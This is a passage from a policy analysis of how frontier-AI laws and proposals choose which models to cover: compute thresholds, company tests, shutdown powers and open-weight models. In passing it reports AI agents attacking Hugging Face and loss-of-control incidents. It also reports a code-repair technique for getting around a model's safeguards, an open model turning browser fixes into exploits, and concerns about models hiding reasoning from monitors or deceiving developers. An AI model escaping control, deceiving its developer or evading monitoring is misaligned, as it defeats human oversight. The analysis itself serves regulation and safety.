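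General law of this kind applies to what happened, regardless of the model's size. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing to Hugging Face, it would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Applying such laws to an AI developer is harder, because a court may have to decide what the company intended or should have foreseen when its agents did something it hadn't asked for. Lawsuits are also slow. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. But each side in a civil case can normally demand documents from the other, so the suit may reveal what OpenAI knew in May, a question the outside investigators had agreed not to pursue.

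The European Commission can ask such questions without going to court. It can request information from the developer of a model with systemic risk to check whether the developer is meeting its duties, without first showing that a serious incident occurred. California's law is weaker here because its Office of Emergency Services waits for reports and has no comparable power to demand answers. But the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It also has to know that there is something to ask about, and in July it could have learned that as easily from Hugging Face's public announcement as from any report the law required.

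## June to December 2026: proposals to redraw the line

In June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and two members of the US House of Representatives each set out a plan for federal rules on frontier AI. Senators negotiated another in September, and California officials published recommendations in November. None of these had become law by early December. The two most detailed plans keep a compute threshold and combine it with criteria about the company, but they differ on those criteria and on who may change the threshold.

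### Which developers they would cover

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The plan combines the EU's compute threshold with an entity-based trigger much like Ball and Ramakrishnan's. Because only revenue from AI counts, a big retailer with a small AI team would not be covered. The spending test would cover a well-funded lab that has nothing to sell yet, which California's revenue test would treat as a small developer.

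The House plan began as a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. They introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 and, as the states do, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. It sorts developers into three tiers by what they and their affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months. Each tier's duties include all those of the tiers below it.

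| Proposal | Compute threshold | Company test | Who could change the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's plan | 10^25 | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | A government agency would review the criteria at least yearly |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | 10^26 | None | An under secretary of commerce, who could only raise it |
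| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Same |
| FRONTIER Act, very large frontier developer | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Same |
| Senate draft | No figure reported | No figure reported | Still under negotiation |

Each of the first two plans covers some companies that the other mostly leaves out. Cedar, the imaginary company whose strong new model took 8 × 10^25 operations, would have the full set of duties for that model under Anthropic's plan, provided enough of its revenue comes from AI, but almost none under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's plan would leave out Birch, which has a model at 2 × 10^26 operations and only $50 million in annual revenue, unless it spent more than $1 billion in a year. The FRONTIER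 Act would require Birch to publish a transparency report and report incidents. Unlike California's law, it would also let the government fine Birch for failing to do so.

The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers apply only to labs that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. A lab that had spent $3 billion but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, which requires neither a safety framework nor an audit.

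The bill creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who must review the thresholds at least every two years and set them where they best separate models and developers that present catastrophic risk from those that don't. The official must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are normally a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the bill only lets the official raise it. If tests in 2028 showed that models trained with 4 × 10^25 operations could help someone build a biological weapon, only Congress could extend the law to them.

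Legislators who distrust regulators might reasonably let them raise the threshold, which releases companies from duties, but not lower it, which imposes duties, with daily penalties, on companies that Congress never considered. The EU lets the Commission move its threshold in either direction, though the Commission had not done so by late July 2026. Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall and suggests adding a capability threshold over time, but it doesn't specify the tests.

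The Senate negotiators, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, seem to have chosen capability as the starting point for deciding which models to cover. Their draft would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. That wording could cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, but somebody would have to decide which capabilities count as the most advanced, and a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered.

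California's recommendations are mostly about duties. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes them as rules for "major developers" and gives no new threshold figure. Two of the recommendations depend on an activity instead of a model's size. According to Random Lengths News, the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. That disclosure would give compute a new legal role, as a measure of how fast a company might be improving its models.

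In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Ziosi and colleagues treat which companies to cover as an implementation question, like how detailed safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They list it among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

### What the covered developers would owe

Anthropic's June plan copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost unchanged. A loss of control would count only if it caused death or injury, and the developer would have 15 days to report an incident. The plan's threshold of 10^25 would have covered many more models, but the developer would have had to report the Hugging Face attack only if the clause on deception applied.

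The FRONTIER Act, introduced a week after Hugging Face announced the attack, drops the injury condition. A developer would have to report any loss of control, or any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. California's recommendations would set the deadline at 48 hours. The FRONTIER Act also counts damage to intangible property towards the billion-dollar test for a catastrophe, which avoids the EU's difficulty with cyberattacks.

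Anthropic then revised its position in a draft federal bill, which it was sharing with a small number of congressional offices in September. A version later reached the press. According to Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems (his statement is reproduced on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi). If the draft keeps the June plan's scope, it comes close to combining a threshold of 10^25 with a duty to report a loss of control that hurt nobody. That combination would have covered the known incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

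The FRONTIER Act's safety standards go beyond those of any of the state laws. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by promising very little. Large developers would need a yearly audit like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions are adequate.

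The bill defines precautions as "adequate" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If a developer expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits, and the model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes on a simple calculation. The bill doesn't prescribe that calculation, and a cautious assessor might reject it, but the definition allows a large enough benefit to justify a real chance of disaster.

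Anthropic's plan has no such formula. Developers would test their models for risks from biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report every six months, and an outside evaluator would publish an opinion on whether the report was sound and whether the evaluator agreed with its conclusions.

In both plans the developer hires its own assessor, which is an obvious weakness. Rif Saurous of METR, which does such work, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reported. The California experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Anthropic's plan raises the idea of agencies rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Industry has objected to the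 audits themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June version of the House plan.

The senators discussed a broader requirement, a duty of care. Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The duty would cover dangers that no legislator has listed. But Reuters couldn't establish what would count as reasonable, and developers might not find out until a court ruled.

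All these proposals would also let the government stop a model, or at least discuss doing so. They differ over whether a judge must agree first.

| Proposal | Who stops the model | Required finding | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Must approve first |
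| FRONTIER Act | The secretary of commerce | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Developer can seek review afterwards |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control | Order stays in force during review unless a court suspends it |
| Senate draft | Undecided | That the model is unsafe | Developer could challenge the decision |

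The entry for Anthropic's draft comes from Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which adds that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). At a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order.

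### Decisions without a published threshold

While legislators debated numerical thresholds, the Trump administration twice acted without one. On 2 June the president signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release, and to help choose the "trusted partners" who would get early access, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and officials decide which models are covered.

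The second case was involuntary. On a Friday evening later that month, the White House shut down two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by imposing export controls on them. The administration, acting on information from Amazon, said that users could get around Fable's safeguards. In thezvi's *AI #173*, Mowshowitz describes the technique as asking Fable to fix a piece of code and then working out from the repair where the weakness had been. He adds that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both already available, easily found the same weaknesses. Officials said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the problem. Mowshowitz thought a fix was impossible, because a model that can repair insecure code must be able to recognise it. The suspension was in its seventh day when he wrote.

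Official discretion as a trigger doesn't go out of date, covers a model however little compute the developer used, and in this case worked within hours. But Anthropic had no rule to consult beforehand. If Mowshowitz is right about the other two models, a capability trigger would have treated them the same as Anthropic's newest models, which the export controls singled out. Anthropic asks for this in its plan, which would apply the same standards to all covered models of equal capability.

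The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still impose export controls if they gave a different reason. It is unclear from accounts of Anthropic's draft bill whether it would prevent a repeat of what happened in June. Baker Botts reads it as barring every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model, but Cimino says it doesn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers.

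### If most Claude models fall below 10^26

The proposals for a lower threshold gained new evidence on 4 December, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and some far less, IT之家 reported. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. McCandlish argued that this threshold alone could now miss capable models, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. He expects progress to accelerate further as AI does more of the work of improving algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

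The claim comes from the company itself, and the report of it gives no total for any model and no counting method. The method could determine whether a model crosses the threshold. A model that used 6 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and another 6 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is below the threshold if only pre-training counts, but above it if the two are added, as the state laws require. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same claim that day, but as a second executive at the company he isn't an independent source.

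Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because the claim supports its own proposal and makes its engineers look unusually efficient. But McCandlish said a threshold of 10^25 would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the claim somewhat more credible, since it could lead to more regulation of Anthropic. McCandlish doesn't have his rivals' figures, so he can't know how they compare.

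The table assumes that he is right and covers a hypothetical Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. "Most" implies that at least one other model exceeded 10^26, so the table treats Anthropic as still being a frontier developer. It also assumes that Anthropic is large enough to meet the company tests.

| Law or proposal | What it would require for this model |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No transparency report, incident report or coverage in the safety framework; safety staff could still report a catastrophic risk from it |
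| New York RAISE Act | No transparency report, incident report or coverage in the safety framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, so the yearly auditor would have no framework duties to check for this model |
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk mitigation, cybersecurity and incident reports, unless Anthropic rebuts the presumption of systemic risk |
| FRONTIER Act | No transparency report, incident report or coverage in the safety framework, and no emergency order against it |
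| Anthropic's plan | Everything in the plan, though a system card only in certain cases |

The state laws would thus apply to Anthropic as a company but would not cover much of what it sells. Anthropic already publishes system cards, so the public wouldn't immediately know less. But cards for the uncovered models would be voluntary, and the company could stop producing them without breaching SB 53's main duties.

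The FRONTIER Act's gap would be harder to repair. The under secretary couldn't lower the threshold, and the bill would bar states from adding their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties. States might therefore be unable to impose these duties on models between 10^25 and 10^26, even though federal law wouldn't cover those models. Those models would also lack the bill's protection against improvised suspensions, which applies only to frontier models.

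Kaplan disclosed his figures in response to a different proposal for a numerical limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called on the industry to accept a common limit on pre-training loss, to guard against unmonitored self-improvement. A lower loss means better prediction, so developers would agree not to go below a certain value. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pre-training loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

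| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A count of total training compute has less of this problem because it can include the compute used for reinforcement learning.

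Kaplan accepts part of Pachocki's worry. A stronger base model can do more of its reasoning internally, where people reading its written reasoning won't see it. A loss cap might therefore help keep models easy to monitor, even if it does little to limit their abilities. Kaplan would instead combine capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build the next one.

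### Capture, from two directions

Critics who dislike regulation and critics who want more of it both accuse Anthropic of serving itself. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said in October 2025 that the company was spreading fear in pursuit of regulatory capture, in which an industry or company gets rules that serve its own interests. He also blamed it for state laws that harmed start-ups.

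The part of the accusation about start-ups does not fit the 2026 proposals well, since Anthropic's plan exempts any developer that has less than $500 million in AI revenue and spends less than $1 billion a year. The accusation is more plausible when applied to large rivals, which would have to change more than Anthropic would. The plan would also create channels for developers to report distillation attacks to the government and one another, which would help the leading companies protect their models from cheaper imitators. There may be good security reasons for these channels, but they would also be worth money to Anthropic.

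People also move between these roles. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Governor Newsom's working group and contributed to the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on that report, has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Ziosi and colleagues disclose all three moves. The moves don't show that anyone wrote rules to please a future employer, but the field is so small that few experts stay independent of the companies for long.

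Mowshowitz, by contrast, called the obligations in Anthropic's June plan unambitious, though acceptable, and he considers the later draft bill weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. He objects most to the requirement that Commerce persuade a judge before stopping a model, because some AI failures can't be undone. Cimino had compared the power to existing rules for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answers that those are ordinary dangers, and that even there an official can get a temporary restraining order without notice. He also thinks the company's preferred evaluator may be the government's only source of information from inside the lab. He considers it a big improvement that the draft lets a court halt a model's internal use.

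Cimino argues in defence that the power to halt a model is open to abuse and needs a meaningful legal standard. That is a fair point after the June suspension, which affected his own company. But it supports holding a prompt hearing more than it supports delaying the halt until a hearing, since the FRONTIER Act also gives the developer a hearing after the model has stopped.

The two sides also disagree about preemption. The June version of the House plan would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The July bill's override is narrower, but Trahan's summary mentions no end date. Under Anthropic's plan, Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the plan's strongest measures. Mowshowitz argues that the draft bill didn't meet this test, and Cimino conceded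 that the company would revise its language to leave states a larger role.

In a letter published in September, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

### The case for keeping 10^26

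Two common arguments for a high compute threshold are much weaker when a law also includes a company test. The first is that a lower threshold could cover start-ups, because a training run of 10^25 operations cost only about $7 million at 2024 prices. Anthropic's plan would exempt them. The second is that a lower threshold would cover more models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast has about twice as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26 by the end of 2028, but Anthropic's plan would count the extra models only if they came from companies big enough to meet its second condition. Those companies would need to produce a new system card only when a model was materially more capable than their earlier ones in one of the four risk areas, or had materially weaker safeguards.

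The proportionality argument is stronger. Heim and Koessler wanted a more accurate trigger for more burdensome duties, and the 2026 proposals are far more burdensome than SB 53. At a threshold of 10^25 operations, rules that allow for emergency shutdowns would apply to models as old as Llama 3.1 405B if a large company had built them. A shutdown would still require evidence about the particular model, but the testing and security duties would apply regardless.

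A legislator might also hesitate to move the threshold on the basis of one company's unverified statement. That doubt is a good reason to collect the figures. If large developers had to give a regulator the training compute of every model they released, confidentially and with a fixed counting method, officials could find out within a year how many frontier models fall between 10^25 and 10^26. This duty would place very little burden on the companies.

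### What Congress and California can do next

The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that a bill might not appear before the election. Trump had said two weeks earlier that existing law was adequate. H.R. 9925 went to committee in July and will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

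Democrats then won the midterm elections and will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but ending a Senate filibuster would normally take four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him with all members voting would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also sees openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain. In December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing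 AI’s worst harms* (2026) expected an uphill battle.

California can act without Congress or the president unless federal law overrides its own. The November recommendations aren't binding, so legislators would have to turn them into bills, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will decide whether to sign any that pass after he takes office. If those bills widen incident reporting but keep SB 53's definition of a frontier model, the 48-hour deadline will not apply to models trained with less than 10^26 operations.

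## What each trigger does to open-weight frontier models

Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies on their own machines, train them further and pass them on. Legislators who want to regulate such models have to decide which models to cover and which of these parties to hold responsible.

### Responsibility for copies under SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made the original developer answerable for "covered model derivatives". According to the text in AGORA, these included exact copies of a covered model and copies combined with other software. The developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives posed no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, even if someone else made them.

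That responsibility ended once someone else had done enough further training. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties itself. At 2024 rental prices and 40 percent of peak chip speed, that much compute cost about $38 million, so a company that met the compute condition would also have met the cost condition.

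The $10 million figure also appeared in the definition of a derivative, which included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars was neither a covered model nor a derivative. Legislators can hardly have intended this, because removing a model's safeguards can be cheap. The bill's testing rules did cover such changes, since developers had to explain how their tests assessed the risk from any later modification.

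SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so nobody had to switch off a downloaded copy. Supporters said in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could open-source any covered model if it ran safety tests first and drew a reasonable conclusion from them. That conclusion would have been harder to reach for an open model, because users could remove its safeguards. The bill forbade releasing a model if it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, so a model that was safe enough for a closed release might fail as an open one.

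### Where the strongest open models fall

SB 1047 would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released while legislators were debating the bill, because the model took only 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Many of the strongest open models since then have come from China and Europe, and their mixture-of-experts designs keep their training compute low.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at six operations per active parameter per token comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

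The table applies the same formula to other open models. The last two columns give the number of training tokens at which each model would cross a threshold. The figures cover pre-training only.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Tokens to reach 10^25 | Tokens to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 128 trillion | 1,280 trillion |
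| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 45 trillion | 450 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | Unknown | Unknown | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 91 to 154 billion (assumed) | Unknown | Unknown | 11 to 18 trillion | 110 to 180 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, could be on either side of the EU threshold. Reaching it would take 34 trillion training tokens, a large but not implausible amount that is about twice what Meta and DeepSeek used. Reaching 10^26 would take 340 trillion, more than the 300 trillion tokens of text that Caputo's source estimated exist in the world. Mistral could reuse text, generate more or rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but it would need to do so on an enormous scale.

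A model's design affects how much compute its training takes. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists Mistral Large 2 with GPT-4o and Grok 4 among the models above 10^25 FLOP. Mistral Large 2 uses all of its 123 billion parameters for every token, so training on about 14 trillion tokens would take it over the threshold. Its successor can store more knowledge and still take less compute to train.

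Kimi K3 is the largest case. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). It almost certainly activates only a small share of its parameters for each token. That would be 91 billion if the share is the same as in Trinity Large, about 3 percent, or 154 billion if it is the same as in DeepSeek-V3, about 5.5 percent. In either case, training it on a dataset like those of earlier models would probably cross 10^25 but fall far short of 10^26.

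American export controls help explain the low totals. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* says Chinese labs have far less compute than American ones, although they can devote a larger share of it to training because AI adoption started later in China. The controls may also encourage open releases. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* expected hosting companies such as Databricks to offer Kimi K3 once its weights were released, which would let Moonshot reach customers through chips that other companies had bought.

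### How far open models trail closed ones

According to scaling01, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so these counts probably overstate the model's relative performance. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* notes that Kimi K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's capabilities index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Kimi K3 was therefore impressive mainly because Chinese models were already improving quickly.

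How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends on what people measure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that they trail by a few months on cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese models in general were six to seven months behind. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* puts the difference in performance at about 15 percent, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores rise. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* says that open models are catching up with the most capable closed ones.

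California's legislature took about nine months to pass SB 53. With a lag of a few months, an ability that first appeared in a closed model could be available for anyone to download before a similar bill became law. Some such abilities are already available. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, so the model could exploit the weaknesses the fixes revealed while users waited for the update.

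### At 10^26, no known duties and a gap for modified models

None of the models in the table appears to cross 10^26. California, New York and Illinois would therefore not require a transparency report or incident report for any of them, and neither would the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with the same threshold. Tencent and Xiaomi, which also release open models, easily exceed California's revenue threshold, but they would have no duties under SB 53 until they trained a frontier model.

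If a developer trained an open model above the threshold, publishing the weights would count as deployment. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". So the developer would have to publish its transparency report by the time it uploaded the weights.

The rules are harder to apply to modified models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that California counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total compute. But a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, yet neither company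 has used more than 10^26. On the law's plain wording, it would be a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer, so nobody would have to file a report.

If a hobbyist downloads a model that is already above the threshold, such as one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and uses another 10^21 operations to remove its safeguards, the hobbyist has no duties under the law. The original developer has to report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but the law doesn't specify whether the hobbyist's version is still one of them.

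SB 1047 would have avoided the second problem by requiring the original developer to take care over most derivatives. It would not have solved the first problem, because its fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered. But the developer would have had to consider, before release, what others might do with the weights.

### At 10^25, the EU exemption disappears

The EU's category of general-purpose AI models starts far below the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute above 10^23 operations as an indicator that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language or turn text into images or video. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about 33 times that figure.

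Developers of open models in this category don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, provide documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. The Commission reasons that an open release already makes a good deal of information public. But weights reveal little about training data, so these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of what they trained on.

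To qualify for the exemption, a developer must use a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the developer may not monetise the model. A research-only licence would probably fail these conditions, so an open-weight model can still get no exemption.

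A model with systemic risk loses the exemption completely. If training Kimi K3 took more than 10^25 operations, Moonshot has all the duties of a closed model's developer, including appointing a representative. The same applies to the developer of a smaller open model that the Commission designates as having systemic risk.

These rules apply to Moonshot even though it is based in China. Under the guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. The developer is responsible for meeting the duties, not the company that hosts the repository. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product sold there, that company becomes the provider. A foreign lab can therefore pass the responsibility to its European customers, who may know much less about how it trained the model.

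Under the exemption, a foreign lab with an open model at 9 × 10^24 operations doesn't need a representative in the EU, though one selling access to a closed model of the same size does. If something goes wrong with the open model, the Commission may have nobody within its reach to ask. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, which include Llama 3.1 405B if Meta offered it in the EU when it was released.

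### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's test, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $16 million at 2024 prices. The stage of additional training that Erben and colleagues examined in Tülu 405B used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, far below that threshold.

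A relative threshold makes sense for most modifications because training on each extra token takes more compute in a larger model. For DeepSeek-V3, the threshold is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, or five trillion extra tokens. For a dense model of any size, it would be the same proportion of the training data, so the rule doesn't favour people who modify large models over those who modify small ones.

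A modifier can become a provider with much less compute if it can't find out or estimate how much the original developer used. The cutoff is then a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. If DeepSeek had kept its figures secret and nobody could estimate them, a company could have become a provider by training the model on 150 billion more tokens, at a cost of about $40,000.

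A modifier usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used, not the original model's history. If the original posed systemic risk, though, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties.

The rule leaves a gap like the one in SB 53. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. But the original model is below the threshold and the addition is less than a third of the original's compute, so neither company is clearly the provider of a model above the threshold. The Commission has more room than California to close the gap, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and the Commission says it will assess cases individually. It also admits that few modifications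 meet the test so far and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

### Revenue and spending are poor measures of an open model's reach

A trigger based on revenue tends to miss companies that give their models away. When another company hosts an open model, much of the income can go to the host, so the developer's revenue may stay small while millions of people use the model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in mid-July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models.

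Spending doesn't separate the relevant companies much better. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) combined. Unless Anthropic spent more than $10 billion, the two together spent less than $1 billion. Salaries and other research costs would add to that, but each company could easily stay below the spending threshold of $1 billion a year in Anthropic's federal plan. One of them, Z.ai, made GLM 5.3, the model that produced the Firefox attacks.

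Officials would struggle to check the figures too. MiniMax and Z.ai have disclosed financial accounts, but these didn't cover all of 2025, so Epoch AI had to use two different twelve-month periods to estimate how much of their research compute went into final training runs. A foreign lab that publishes no accounts would be harder to check, and an American regulator would have little power to compel it to disclose them.

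Meta is the clearest example of an open developer that an entity-based trigger would cover. If the duties applied to every model a large company builds, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would allow, Meta would have to meet them for any future Llama model, however little compute its training used. The trigger would exempt universities and small labs that share their work, as open-model advocates want, but it would also exempt a small lab whose open model could help someone build a biological weapon.

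### Capability tests are easy to run and come too late

Outsiders can test an open model without anyone's permission. A regulator in Sacramento could download Kimi K3 the day Moonshot published it, remove the safeguards and see what it could do. To test a closed model without safeguards, the regulator would need the developer's help. A capability trigger would also cover GLM 5.3 without anyone having to estimate its compute or find out what Z.ai spends.

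But thousands of others could download the model on the same day. If the tests found a serious danger, the regulator could warn people and tell domestic hosts to remove the model, but those who already had copies would keep them. For an open model, a capability trigger therefore works properly only before release, when the developer may be the only one with access. The developer of a closed model can test roughly the product that people will use, but testers of an open model also have to anticipate what others might bring out by fine-tuning it.

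An incident-based trigger is even weaker. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident fits open models badly. Someone who downloads published weights has permission, so the clause on unauthorised access can hardly apply. The clause on deception covers only a model that deceives its developer, and a downloaded copy would deceive whoever was running it. The remaining clauses require actual injury or catastrophe. Even then, California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and the developer might learn of it from the news or never find out which model was involved.

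The user, the host or the victim would usually know about an incident first. A hospital that was attacked could report it to California's Office of Emergency Services but wouldn't have to, and it may be unable to tell which model the attackers used.

### What a developer can still do after release

The table compares a developer that keeps its model on its own servers with one that has published the weights.

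| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
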